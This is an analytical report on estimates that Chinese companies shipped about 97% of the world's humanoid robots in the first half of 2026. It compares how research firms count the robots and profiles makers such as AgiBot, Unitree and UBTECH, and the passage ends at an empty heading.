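# China's 97% share of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026

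## What the August 2026 report said

The California research firm Smart Analytics Global (SAG) estimated in August 2026 that Chinese companies had shipped more than 97% of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of the year. A humanoid robot has a human-like head, torso and two arms. Some walk on two legs and others roll on a wheeled base. The usual argument for the shape is that it lets robots work in places and with tools designed for people.

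SAG put world shipments for the six months at about 19,100 robots, up from about 5,100 in the first half of 2025. Two Chinese companies, AgiBot of Shanghai and Unitree Robotics of Hangzhou, shipped roughly three-quarters of the 19,100. Other counts for the same period are higher, from about 22,000 (Counterpoint Research, 2026) to more than 40,000 from China alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports that an industry committee announced the higher figure in Beijing.

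### How the figure became public

SAG appears to have released its report on Sunday 9 August, based on a South China Morning Post story that Human Progress excerpted. Bloomberg published the main figures the next day, and much of the later coverage traces back to its story. The Emirati state news agency, WAM (2026), carried it the same day. In China, the state broadcaster CCTV's finance channel cited Bloomberg, and the business news site Yicai then relayed CCTV's item in *上半年中国人形机器人出货量占全球97% 智元超越宇树登顶人形机器人出货榜首* (2026).

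China's English-language state press reported the figure on Tuesday. Global Times' *China takes 97% of H1 global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) paired it with other news from 10 August, when Unitree opened subscriptions for its shares on the way to becoming the first humanoid robot maker to list on a mainland Chinese exchange. The timing helped the figure, which was an analyst's estimate, become national news.

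All these stories rely on one firm's count, so repetition across outlets doesn't make the 97% figure more reliable. The shorter reports, from WAM and Yicai, left out SAG's estimate of how many of the robots Chinese customers bought, which readers need to interpret that figure.

### The main figures

SAG calculated that shipments grew 272% from the first half of 2025, to about 3.7 times their earlier level. China Daily's *Chinese humanoid robot makers hold 97% global shipments in H1* (2026) incorrectly describes shipments as "nearly tripling".

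AgiBot shipped about 8,400 robots, or 44% of the world total, and Unitree about 5,900, or 31%, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Other makers shipped the remaining 4,800 or so, and most of those robots also came from China. If Chinese companies shipped at least 97% of the 19,100 robots shipped worldwide, makers in all other countries shipped fewer than 600 combined.

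AgiBot's lead was new. SAG estimated that its shipments grew 562% in a year, according to Humanoid Guide's *AgiBot overtakes Unitree in humanoid shipments before IPOs*, which cites the South China Morning Post. Unitree's grew 170%, according to *机构称中国机器人全球出货量占比超七成，上半年智元出货量超宇树* by the Yicai reporter 胡 (2026). These rates imply that AgiBot shipped about 1,300 humanoids in the first half of 2025 and Unitree about 2,200. Semafor's *AgiBot passes Unitree as China’s top humanoid exporter* (2026) adds that AgiBot shipped more humanoids in the first half of 2026 than Unitree did in all of 2025.

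### Makers, buyers and shipments

Companies based in China built 97% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. SAG also estimated that Chinese customers bought more than 85% of all the robots shipped.

Together, the two shares give a rough estimate of exports. Customers outside China bought at most 15 per cent of the 19,100 robots shipped, or about 2,900. Makers outside China shipped fewer than 600. If both Chinese shares are close to the minimums that SAG gave, then at least 2,300 Chinese humanoids went to foreign customers, and Chinese makers supplied about four in five of the robots bought outside China. On these figures, Chinese companies also lead in the much smaller market abroad, so their high overall share does not come only from a large home market that foreign companies fail to enter. These estimates are rough because both percentages are rounded.

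The press sometimes confuses maker share with buyer share. The market research company IDC put China at about 77.9% of its own, larger total for the same half-year. The body of 胡's article presents this figure as the size of the Chinese market, which would make it a buyer share, comparable to SAG's 85%. The headline presents it as the share of Chinese robots in world shipments. That makes IDC appear to disagree with SAG's 97% by almost 20 points, when the two firms may have measured different things.

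A shipment is a robot that its maker has sent to a customer or distributor, whether or not it has been put to use. Shipments can be lower than production. Unitree built more than 6,000 humanoids in 2025 and shipped more than 5,500, according to ifeng's *中国厂商拿下全球97%人形机器人市场，智元超宇树居第一* (2026), so several hundred finished machines had not left by the end of the year. The production milestones that companies announce are higher still because they are cumulative. Global Times noted that AgiBot's 15,000th robot came off the line on 28 June 2026, but that total goes back to the company's first machine and uses the broader label "embodied AI robot", so it is not comparable with the 8,400 that SAG counted for six months.

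Full-size humanoids are about as tall as an adult. Small ones are about the height of a child or shorter, cost less, and sell mostly for research, teaching and entertainment. Wheeled humanoids have a human-like upper body on a rolling base, which makes them more stable and cheaper but unsuited to stairs and rough ground. AgiBot sells all three types, in its full-size A series, compact X series and wheeled G series. Unitree depends much more on one small model, the G1. SAG cited the G series as one reason for AgiBot's growth in humanoids, so SAG's count evidently includes at least some robots without legs.

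In unit shipments, unlike revenue, a child-sized robot that dances on stage counts the same as a full-size machine on a production line. According to IDC estimates reported by CGTN (2026), the world's humanoid makers took in about $440 million in 2025, an average of about $24,000 a robot, and full-size machines brought in 41.6% of the money. Yet only 1,300 of the roughly 5,200 humanoids that IDC credited to AgiBot that year were full-size.

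### The market in 2025

Analysts disagree about how many humanoids companies shipped in 2025. The London consultancy Omdia estimated about 13,000 worldwide, according to Xinhua's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026), while IDC estimated about 18,000. Counterpoint expects shipments to grow 210% to more than 50,000 in 2026, which implies about 16,000 in 2025. Smart Analytics Global (SAG) itself estimated about 16,400 in April 2026. Its *Humanoid and Quadruped Robot Shipments to Grow 73% CAGR Through 2030* put combined 2025 shipments of humanoids and robot dogs at nearly 53,000, of which 31% were humanoids.

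The same firms disagreed on who led. Omdia put AgiBot first with more than 5,100 robots, ahead of Unitree with 4,200 and UBTECH of Shenzhen with 1,000. IDC also ranked AgiBot first. SAG ranked Unitree first with 34% of humanoids, or about 5,600. South China Morning Post's *China’s Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025* gave a similar figure of 5,500 or more, citing a person with knowledge of the matter. Estimates for the whole industry deserve a wide margin of error, since those for one of its two largest companies differ by 1,300 robots.

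Estimates of China's share were in closer agreement. Barclays put it at around 85% for 2025, according to Fortune (2026). A Chinese study cited by ifeng found 84.7% of about 17,000 robots. Morgan Stanley estimated about 90%, according to The Next Web's *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*.

Compared with those numbers, 97% looks like a rise of seven to twelve points in half a year. Some of the rise is probably real, because AgiBot and Unitree grew so fast. But the figures come from different sources, and SAG's own earlier estimates do not help much. Its April estimate that Chinese makers held 85% of the 2025 market covers both humanoids and robot dogs, as does its estimate that China accounted for over 60% of demand. The apparent rise in China's share of demand to 85% is therefore just as hard to interpret.

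The 272% growth rate compares the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. If companies shipped 16,400 humanoids in 2025 and 5,100 of those in the first half, they shipped about 11,300 in the second half. The 19,100 shipped in early 2026 is then a rise of about 70% in six months. This is still very fast, but it is far below 272%, because more than 40% of the year's increase of 14,000 robots had already come by the second half of 2025. In August, SAG forecast nearly 60,000 robots for all of 2026 and said this would nearly triple the previous year's total. But a third of 60,000 is 20,000, well above 16,400. Either SAG raised its estimate for 2025 between April and August, or it used "nearly triple" loosely. If it raised the estimate, and the extra robots belong to the second half of 2025, growth in early 2026 was slower than 70%.

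SAG also counts shipments of robot dogs, another market that Unitree leads. In April, SAG estimated that companies shipped more than 36,000 robot dogs in 2025, over twice the number of humanoids. Even after the surge, humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 were about half the 2025 total for robot dogs. SAG considered robot dogs further along in practical use because their buyers had clearer tasks for them, while humanoids attracted more investment and government attention.

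### SAG's cautions

SAG named training data, AI models, reliability, manipulation accuracy, safety and cost as problems that remain despite the number of robots shipped. Several of these problems are connected. The AI model that controls a robot learns largely from recordings of robots carrying out tasks, and people have to produce many of those recordings by guiding the machines by hand. When there are too few recordings, the robot grasps and places things less accurately and fails more often. Failures in a heavy machine with moving arms are a safety risk, particularly if people work next to it. A robot that often needs people to step in also saves its owner little labour, even if it was cheap to buy.

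Linda Sui, SAG's founder, added two non-engineering risks, regulatory uncertainty and geopolitics. The regulatory uncertainty concerned robots that look and behave very much like people, a new line of companionship products whose commercial potential she called unproven, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI’s house of disorder*. On geopolitics, the United States had closed its market to most new foreign-made models less than two weeks before the report came out.

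SAG had been blunter about demand in April, when it described 2025's growth as largely supply-driven. It attributed the growth to more mature suppliers, better AI, and money and support from investors and governments. Sui expected pressure on companies to merge or close from 2027, above all on those that had "expanded capacity ahead of proven demand". The August figures partly ease that worry, since SAG classed more than 70% of shipments as industrial or commercial, against about 50% a year earlier. But the label describes what a robot is for and does not measure how much work it does. According to UDN's *大陸人形機器人占全球出貨逾97% 智元超車宇樹登市占第一*, Bloomberg's story cautioned that not many humanoids were yet in commercial or production use.

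## How the robots are counted, and why the totals disagree

SAG's 19,100 is the lowest of at least six totals for January to June 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 robots worldwide. IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to ITHome (2026), and the consultancy Frost & Sullivan put sales at 36,000, according to UDN's *大陸人形機器人出貨 占全球78%* (2026). Two Chinese groups counted only Chinese makers, yet their totals exceed the worldwide counts from SAG, Counterpoint and IDC. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claimed over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* (2026) describes the Alliance as a mainland new-media account, although its name suggests a trade body. The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 reported over 40,000 at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, according to Tao and Zhang.

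| Publisher | Date in 2026 | Total for the half-year | Stated definition | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAG | 9–10 August | About 19,100, worldwide | None published; evidently includes some wheeled robots | Sells market reports |
| Counterpoint | 20 August | Over 22,000, worldwide | None in its release, which discusses wheeled models | Sells research and consulting to technology companies |
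| IDC | 29 September | Nearly 25,000, worldwide | Its own hardware classification | Sells market trackers |
| The Alliance | By 21 August | Over 30,000, Chinese makers only | Complete robots of every size, on legs, wheels or other bases | A media account focused on the industry |
| Frost & Sullivan | Around September | 36,000 sold, worldwide | None reported | Sells research and consulting |
| Committee of 100 | 20 August | Over 40,000, Chinese makers only | None disclosed | Industry body |

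The committee's total spread quickly, and Beijing Municipal Government's *2026 World Robot Conference Concludes* (2026) repeated it. 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, noted that the committee had not disclosed how it counted. Days later, Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) still used 19,100, so China's state press was circulating two totals, one more than double the other.

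### How trackers build a total

Research firms generally count robots maker by maker, collecting what companies announce or file, checking it against suppliers, and estimating the rest. IDC describes robot market data as fragmented and without a standard benchmark. It updates its figures for each maker every quarter, and its team in China tracks about 90% of world humanoid shipments by maker. Counterpoint Research's *Robotics* lists supply-chain and component tracking among the firm's services. Parts are a useful check because every robot of a given model needs the same number of actuators, the units that move its joints, so actuator supply limits how many robots a maker can build. The Alliance based what it called an estimate on companies' public data, past production and sales, and market information.

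Company filings provide a rough check on such estimates. Unitree shipped 5,511 humanoids in 2025, according to 廖's summary of its listing prospectus. Omdia had estimated 4,200, about 24% too low. SAG's estimate of about 5,600 was much closer, but SAG published it in April, three months after Unitree announced shipments of more than 5,500. The match is therefore weak evidence of how well SAG counts companies that don't publish shipment figures.

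UBTECH's sales allow a similar check for 2026. The company sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half, according to KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026). IDC credited it with 900, and Counterpoint's 4.4% share works out at about 990. SAG's 4% share, which appeared in TMTPost's *上半年中国人形机器人出货量全球占比超97%* (2026), works out at between 670 and 860 after allowing for rounding. IDC came closest, but it published a month after UBTECH's results, while SAG and Counterpoint published before them. An error of 10 or 20% for a single maker seems normal when the tracker has no filing to work from.

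Shipments from AgiBot, the largest maker in all three firms' counts, are harder to check. The company gave its first-half shipments as 9,700 in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), citing Counterpoint. That is the highest of the three firms' estimates, and AgiBot (2026) had already publicised it in a press release on the day Counterpoint published. AgiBot knows how many robots it shipped, so its endorsement is some evidence for the estimate. But it also had a reason to prefer the highest estimate, and repeating Counterpoint's number adds no new data.

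### Where the firms differ by company

The table compares the three firms' estimates with the companies' own figures. The numbers marked "about" for Galbot, UBTECH and Leju are a rounded market share multiplied by the estimating firm's total.

| Maker | SAG | Counterpoint | IDC | Company's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 8,400 | 9,700 | 8,600 | About 10,000 built |
| Unitree | 5,900 | Over 7,000 | 5,000 | – |
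| Galbot | About 950 | Over 1,100 | 400 | – |
| UBTECH | About 760 | About 990 | 900 | 921 full-size; 16,123 of all sizes |
| Leju | About 570 | 650 | 460 | – |
| Everyone else | About 2,500 | About 3,100 | About 9,600 | – |

SAG and Counterpoint rank the same five makers in the same order and both give Unitree 31% of the market, as Forbes noted in a passage that Counterpoint reposted. Counterpoint's total is probably about 22,500, because AgiBot's 9,700 robots made up 43.1% of it. That is about 3,400 more than SAG's total, and AgiBot and Unitree account for about 2,400 of the difference. The two firms seem to count much the same kinds of robot and to disagree mainly about how many AgiBot and Unitree shipped.

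IDC's total is higher because it counted more robots from makers other than AgiBot and Unitree. It credited those two with 13,600 robots between them, fewer than SAG did. *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, gives IDC's figures for ten companies, which together shipped only about 17,300 robots. IDC ranked one of them, Booster Robotics, third with 1,000 robots, but the company appears in neither of the other firms' top fives.

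This leaves roughly 7,500 robots without a named maker. The last company on the list, Figure AI of the United States, shipped only dozens. If the list is a complete top ten, the rest must have come from more than 70 other companies, each shipping fewer than a hundred robots. China has over 140 humanoid makers, so this is possible, but it seems more likely that the list leaves out some large sellers. IDC noted that small, cheap humanoids for children's education and companionship had begun to reach households through online shops. Their makers may be among the missing sellers.

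Galbot has the widest relative gap, with Counterpoint's figure nearly three times IDC's. Excluding wheeled robots, which Galbot makes, would not explain the gap, since IDC includes Galbot and reports a slightly higher figure than SAG for AgiBot, which also sells wheeled models. The gap may come from how the research firms treat robots that Galbot still owns. Galbot supplies robots for unmanned pharmacies and is opening "Galaxy Space Capsule" sites across China. If it runs some of these sites itself, one research firm may count the robots there as shipped while the other treats them as Galbot's own equipment. Neither Counterpoint nor IDC has explained its figure.

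### Wheels

Unitree objected to how trackers compared it with AgiBot. On 22 January 2026, after several firms had ranked AgiBot first for 2025, Unitree announced that it had shipped over 5,500 "pure" humanoids. It said the figure excluded two-armed machines on wheels and asked the industry to compare robot types separately, according to Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?*.

Unitree stood to gain from this, because its humanoid sales depend on a legged model. The Chinese industry uses "humanoid" more broadly. A classification from a Chinese telecommunications laboratory, reproduced by the World Internet Conference, treats wheeled machines as one of the main kinds. Still, readers cannot tell from most of these totals how many walking robots companies shipped.

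AgiBot's first place depends partly on whether wheeled robots are counted. Of its first 5,000 robots, 1,412 (28%) belonged to the wheeled G series. If the same proportion held in the first half of 2026, SAG's total of 8,400 for AgiBot included about 6,000 robots from the other two series, slightly more than Unitree's 5,900. The same rough correction would put both companies at about 7,000 on Counterpoint's figures and leave AgiBot clearly ahead only on IDC's. SAG cited the G series as one reason for AgiBot's growth, so the wheeled proportion may well have risen, which would favour Unitree further.

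### Very small robots

Including small robots can change a total far more than including wheeled ones. By its own count, UBTECH sold 16,123 humanoids in the first half of 2026, which would make it the world's largest maker, ahead of AgiBot. But only 921 of them were full-size. SAG, Counterpoint and IDC all report figures close to 921 for UBTECH, so they evidently left out the smaller ones.

UBTECH's small humanoids are far cheaper than its full-size ones. In 2025 it sold 12,759 robots in its lower humanoid category for 48 million yuan, according to Gasgoo's *UBTECH 2025 "Report Card"*. That averages about 3,800 yuan ($540) each. Its 1,079 full-size robots brought in 820 million yuan that year, or about $109,000 each, including related services. UBTECH defines full-size humanoids as over 160 cm tall, not toys and not remote-controlled, according to Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's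 *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). This definition implies that at least some of its other humanoids are toys or remote-controlled.

UBTECH's small robots could explain most of the gap between the low and high totals. Adding the 15,202 small robots to SAG's total gives about 34,300, to Counterpoint's about 37,700 and to IDC's about 40,200. Frost & Sullivan's 36,000 and the committee's 40,000 fall within or very near that range, but neither organization has confirmed that it counted the small robots. The committee published eight days before UBTECH's results, so it would have needed an estimate or figures from the company. The Alliance did count them in the company ranking that HK01 reported, which put UBTECH first with all 16,123.

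### Built, shipped, sold or rented

A robot can be counted when it leaves the production line, when it leaves the factory or when the customer accepts it. According to its prospectus, Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and shipped 5,511. It booked only 5,215 as sales, because customers had not formally accepted some of the shipped machines by the end of December. Unitree's January statement had put production at over 6,500, though the two production figures may cover different sets of machines. The highest of these totals is about a quarter above the lowest.

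The Alliance ranked AgiBot by production. AgiBot had built 5,000 robots by the end of 2025 and 15,000 by 28 June 2026, so the Alliance credited it with about 10,000 for the half-year. The Alliance acknowledged that production is not the same as sales but argued that AgiBot builds to order and holds little stock. The three research firms' estimates equal 84 to 97% of that production, which is plausible for a company whose output was rising fast. After building its 10,000th robot in March, AgiBot (2026) described "a significant portion" of the 10,000 as already active, so some were not yet active.

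Labels also change as figures are repeated. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) calls all 15,000 of AgiBot's machines humanoids, although AgiBot's own label is broader. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* describes the 2025 total of 16,000 as installations. Counterpoint's growth forecast for 2026 shipments starts from almost the same number, so the company appears to use "installations" and "shipments" interchangeably.

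Production totals can be lower than shipment totals. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, put the country's 2025 production at 12,800 humanoids, but the Chinese study behind the 84.7% share for that year found 14,400 shipped. Chinese makers could have shipped 1,600 more robots than they built only if they had large stocks left over from 2024, when the industry was much smaller, so the two counts probably cover different machines.

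Rentals also make shipments harder to count. Counterpoint reports that AgiBot's X2 is widely used in China's market for hired entertainment robots. A robot that AgiBot sells to an independent rental company is an ordinary shipment, however often it is later rented out. But AgiBot also promotes a robot rental service, ShareBot, and robots that a maker transfers to its own rental business have not reached an outside customer. None of the six publishers has explained whether it counts such transfers.

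Robots that a company builds for its own factories raise the same question. This affects the comparison between countries, because an American carmaker can build many humanoids for its own plants without shipping any.

### Revenue as a clue

Average revenue per robot gives some indication of what each firm counted. IDC estimated revenue of $740 million for the half-year, or about $29,600 a robot. Frost & Sullivan estimated $540 million, or $15,000 a robot. SAG has published only a forecast for all of 2026, which TechRepublic reported as $1.6 billion from nearly 60,000 robots, or about $27,000 each. SAG and IDC appear to be counting similar mixes of robots, and Frost & Sullivan a cheaper mix.

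UBTECH's small robots would explain much of the difference. At their 2025 price, 15,202 of them would bring in only about $8 million. Without them, Frost & Sullivan's total would fall to about 20,800 robots, between SAG's total and Counterpoint's, and its average would rise to roughly $25,600, close to SAG's. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is consistent with the lower and higher totals describing much the same market, except that the higher ones include a large group of very cheap machines.

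Frost & Sullivan counted more robots than IDC but reported $200 million less revenue. Different counts alone cannot explain this, because extra robots add revenue. The two firms must also value robots differently, perhaps because one includes services or uses retail prices and the other does not. Their revenue estimates for 2025 were closer. Frost & Sullivan gave UBTECH 24.8% of that year's revenue, and UBTECH's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025* reports 820.6 million yuan from full-size humanoids. These figures imply a world market of about $480 million, close to IDC's $440 million.

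Average revenue per robot also depends heavily on which robots sell. IDC's average fell from about $37,000 in the first half of 2025 to $29,600 a year later, and Yeniçağ attributed the drop to larger-scale production. But IDC's figures for the whole of 2025 average only $24,000. Either the average rose again in early 2026 or IDC revised its data, and neither fits a steady fall in prices. A few expensive machines can change the average substantially. UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports 590.3 million yuan, about $88 million, from full-size robots and services, which equals 12% of IDC's world revenue from less than 4% of the robots IDC counted.

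### Percentages that measure different things

IDC's 77.9% is the share of humanoid robots bought by customers in China. ITHome describes it as the size of the Chinese market, at just over 19,000 robots, and Yeniçağ reports that Chinese customers made 78% of the world's purchases while Chinese companies made more than 95% of shipments. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) misreports the figure by saying that China "shipped" more than 19,000 robots, and UDN's headline makes the same mistake. The mistake is easy to make because SAG's worldwide total is also about 19,000.

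UDN also reports that AgiBot had 35% of the world market and over 45% of the Chinese market. Someone probably got the second figure by dividing AgiBot's worldwide shipments of 8,600 robots by the 19,000 robots bought in China. That share would be right only if AgiBot had sold almost nothing abroad, but the company says a substantial number of its robots go to Europe, North America and other parts of Asia.

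The 86% in Counterpoint's release is the combined share of the five largest makers, but Yeniçağ's *Geleceğin iş gücü üretim hatlarına iniyor* (2026) presents it as Chinese manufacturers' total share. All five are Chinese, so China's share is at least 86%, and the other 14% includes dozens of smaller Chinese companies. Semafor confused total shipments with exports in a headline that called AgiBot China's top humanoid "exporter". Most of those shipments went to customers in China.

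SAG and IDC report similar shares for robots made by Chinese companies but very different shares for robots bought by customers in China. SAG's figures put the market outside China at no more than 2,900 robots, while IDC's put it at about 5,500. IDC's figures imply that Chinese makers exported at least 4,200 robots and supplied more than three-quarters of that foreign market, similar to the four in five implied by SAG's figures.

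### How far the 97% moves

If Chinese makers account for more than 97% of 19,100 robots, all other makers combined account for fewer than about 570. If they account for more than 95% of IDC's 25,000, the others account for fewer than about 1,250. The next table applies both upper limits on foreign robots to each total, adding them to the figures from the Alliance and the committee, which counted only Chinese makers.

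| Total | Chinese maker share if others shipped 570 | Share if others shipped 1,250 |
|---|---|---|
| SAG, 19,100 | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| Counterpoint, about 22,500 | 97.5% | 94.4% |
| IDC, about 25,000 | 97.7% | 95.0% |
| The Alliance, 30,000 plus others | 98.1% | 96.0% |
| Frost & Sullivan, 36,000 | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| Committee of 100, 40,000 plus others | 98.6% | 97.0% |

The highest world total is more than double the lowest, yet China's share stays between 93.5% and 98.6%. The lower ceiling is probably closer to the truth. IDC counted only dozens of robots shipped by Figure AI, the one foreign company among the ten listed. Apptronik, Agility Robotics, 1X and Boston Dynamics were still concentrating on development. Makers like these would struggle to ship 1,250 robots between them.

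The committee's 97% figure is only weak support for SAG's. With 40,000 Chinese robots, a 97% share implies about 1,240 from other countries, more than twice SAG's maximum. The committee may have found more foreign robots, or it may have combined its own total with a percentage that was already well known, but it has not published enough to show which.

Narrower definitions lower China's share by different amounts. If SAG had excluded wheeled robots, meaning all of Galbot's and 28% of AgiBot's, its total would have fallen to about 15,800 and the Chinese share to about 96%. Excluding small robots would lower the share more, because Chinese companies make so many of them. IDC's 2025 figures suggest that a quarter of AgiBot's humanoids were full-size, which would be 2,100 of the 8,400 that SAG counted, or about 3,000 with UBTECH's 921 added. Even if all 570 foreign robots were full-size, AgiBot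 and UBTECH alone would give China about 84% of the full-size market. Counting full-size robots from Unitree, Leju and other Chinese companies would raise that share.

Counting robots that companies keep for their own use could also lower China's share. If SAG missed about 1,500 of these robots at American and other foreign makers and none at Chinese makers, the share would fall from 97% to 90%.

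Chinese makers shipped more than nine in ten humanoids by every published total, and Chinese customers bought more than three-quarters by both available estimates. SAG, Counterpoint and IDC all report that shipments grew at least 270% from a year earlier. The number of robots shipped is much less certain. A total of 19,000 to 25,000 is reasonable for machines more advanced than a cheap household gadget, while 40,000 is possible only under a much broader definition of a humanoid robot.

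## The companies and their machines

AgiBot, Unitree, Galbot, UBTECH and Leju Robotics accounted for 86% of global humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research. A sixth Chinese company, Booster Robotics, entered Counterpoint's top five in the third quarter. The companies' robots vary widely in size and price. Unitree's G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and starts at just under 100,000 yuan ($15,000). UBTECH received an average of about 641,000 yuan ($95,000), including services, for each full-size robot it sold.

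| Maker | Model | Size and base | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | X2 | Small (about 1.3 m), legs | Hired entertainment, guiding visitors, research |
| AgiBot | A3 | Full-size, legs | Commercial and industrial work |
| AgiBot | G2 | Wheels | Loading and assembly on production lines |
| Unitree | G1 | Small (about 1.3 m), legs | Research, teaching, stage shows |
| Unitree | H1, H2 | Full-size, legs | Research, performance |
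| UBTECH | Walker S2 | Full-size, legs | Carrying and sorting in factories |
| UBTECH | Cruzr Y1 | Wheels | Moving bins and cartons |
| UBTECH | Walker C1 | Full-size, legs | Tours, reception, education |
| UBTECH | U1 | Full-size, lifelike body and face | Companionship, reception |
| Galbot | S1 | Wheels | Heavy loads in factories and warehouses |
| Leju | Kuavo series | Full-size, legs | Recording training data |
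| Booster | T1, K1 | Small, legs | Software development, teaching, robot contests |

AgiBot is the youngest of the three largest makers. It was founded in Shanghai in February 2023 and began mass production of the X2 and G2 in 2025, according to Bug's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026). Counterpoint Research describes AgiBot's growth across its three product lines as balanced. The company has adapted the X2 into several commercial versions. Groups of G2s work on lines making consumer electronics for Longcheer Technology and car parts for Joyson Electronics.

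Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016, and for seven years the company sold robot dogs. It launched its first humanoid, the full-size H1, in August 2023. The G1 followed in 2024 and was the first to sell in large numbers, according to Unitree's prospectus. By the time of the prospectus, Unitree had released four series of humanoids, not counting wheeled models.

UBTECH, a Shenzhen company listed in Hong Kong, focuses on carmakers and electronics factories. It expects to ship 5,000 robots from its Walker S series in 2026, up from an earlier forecast of 2,000 to 3,000. It aims to produce 10,000 full-size humanoids of all kinds this year, according to KrASIA. UBTECH also sells small educational robots, including the Wukong and the desktop Yanshee.

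Galbot works mainly in retail. Its robots work in unmanned pharmacies that it runs with the delivery company Meituan, and in March it announced successful tests on production lines at the battery maker CATL. Leju, also from Shenzhen, supplies centres where people record training data, and uses Huawei's cloud service to train and update its robots. Booster's customers are mostly developers, schools and teams that enter robot contests. ITHome (2026) attributes their repeat orders to low prices and open software.

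### How much of the volume is small

Counterpoint calls AgiBot's X series and Unitree's G1 the "workhorses" of the small-humanoid market. SAG's published figures don't separate robots by size, but other data allow a rough estimate of the split.

IDC classed a quarter of AgiBot's 2025 humanoids as full-size, and 28% of the company's first 5,000 robots had wheels. If these groups don't overlap, a little under half of AgiBot's robots belonged to the small X series. That would be about 4,000 of the 8,400 AgiBot robots in SAG's count for the first half of 2026. If IDC classed the wheeled robots as full-size, as many as 6,300 could be small.

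Wang said in November that Unitree had made between 10,000 and 20,000 G1s since May 2024, according to Global Times. Unitree's filing for 2025 and Counterpoint's estimates for 2026 add up to about 16,700 humanoids of all models shipped by the end of September. The low end of Wang's range is 60% of that total and the high end is above it, so G1s probably made up at least 3,500, and possibly all, of the 5,900 robots that SAG credited to Unitree.

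The two companies' small robots would make up between two-fifths and two-thirds of the 19,100 humanoids that SAG counted worldwide. Including Booster's would raise that share slightly.

### How AgiBot passed Unitree

Both companies grew quickly, but AgiBot grew much faster. It took nearly three years to build its first 5,000 robots and about nine months to build the next 15,000. TrendForce's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) attributes the faster production to standardised parts, joint development with suppliers and production organised around orders.

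AgiBot also has more kinds of customer, since a rental company can buy the X2 and a factory can buy the G2. Unitree concentrates on two-legged robots, and most of its customers buy in small batches for entertainment or research, according to ITHome. AgiBot's lead over Unitree in SAG's count may disappear if wheeled robots are excluded, as the earlier estimate showed.

Omdia, IDC and Counterpoint had all ranked AgiBot first for 2025, so China Daily's report that AgiBot had overtaken Unitree "for the first time" was true only of SAG's rankings. Counterpoint gave AgiBot 31% of the 2025 market, or about 5,000 robots, and Unitree 27%, or about 4,300.

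SAG's ranking for 2025, which puts Unitree first, fits the companies' own records better. Unitree reported 5,511 shipments in its filing, more than any of the three firms estimated for AgiBot. By June, Fortune was citing an Omdia figure of more than 5,000 robots for each company, so Omdia had apparently raised its original estimate of 4,200 for Unitree.

The estimates for AgiBot may also have been too high. TrendForce says AgiBot's output rose from 1,000 robots to 5,000 during 2025. If these are cumulative totals, as AgiBot's later milestones are, the company built closer to 4,000 that year than to the 5,100 that Omdia estimated. Some trackers may have counted every robot AgiBot had ever built as shipped in a single year.

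Trackers may be undercounting Unitree in 2026 as well. El Diario's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that in August Unitree was advertising that it had built 18,000 two-legged robots. Its 2025 shipments and Counterpoint's estimate for the first half of 2026 add up to about 12,500, and it sold few humanoids before 2025. Summer production and unsold stock could explain much of the difference. If they don't, Unitree shipped more in the first half than the trackers estimate, and AgiBot's lead was smaller.

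### The third quarter

Counterpoint estimated that companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoids from July to September, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000. AgiBot stayed first with 28.8%, ahead of Unitree with 26.1% and UBTECH with 19.8%. The next table converts these market shares into approximate shipments and compares them with each maker's quarterly average in the first half.

| Maker | Average per quarter, first half | Third quarter |
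|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 4,850 | 4,600 |
| Unitree | 3,500 | 4,200 |
| UBTECH | 500 | 3,200 |
| Booster | Under 325 | 850 |
| Galbot | 560 | 800 |
| All makers | 11,250 | 16,000 |

AgiBot's share fell from 43% to 29%, mainly because the market grew while its own shipments stayed about level. AgiBot and Unitree's combined share fell from 74% to 55%. TrendForce had predicted in April that the two would hold nearly 80% of the market in 2026.

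UBTECH supplied more than half of the market's increase. It shipped 3,200 robots in three months, more than the 2,000 full-size humanoids it had sold in the previous year and a half. Counterpoint attributes the rise to a new "bionic" series, the U1, which is designed to look and behave like a person. According to UBTECH, the U1 comes in male and female versions and has 88 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), 19 of them in the face. The company launched it for companionship, but the buyers ITHome describes want it for front desks, guided tours and exhibitions.

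Putting more robots on production lines was not the main reason UBTECH rose to third place. Its filings can't yet confirm the figure because the latest accounts end in June.

Booster also rose sharply, though by fewer robots. It had been outside Counterpoint's top five in the first half, when fifth-placed Leju shipped 650. ITHome lists Galbot fourth, but the shares it reports put Booster ahead, as does Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Leju dropped out of the top five but did not necessarily ship fewer robots, because fifth place now required about 800 in a single quarter.

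### Revenue per robot

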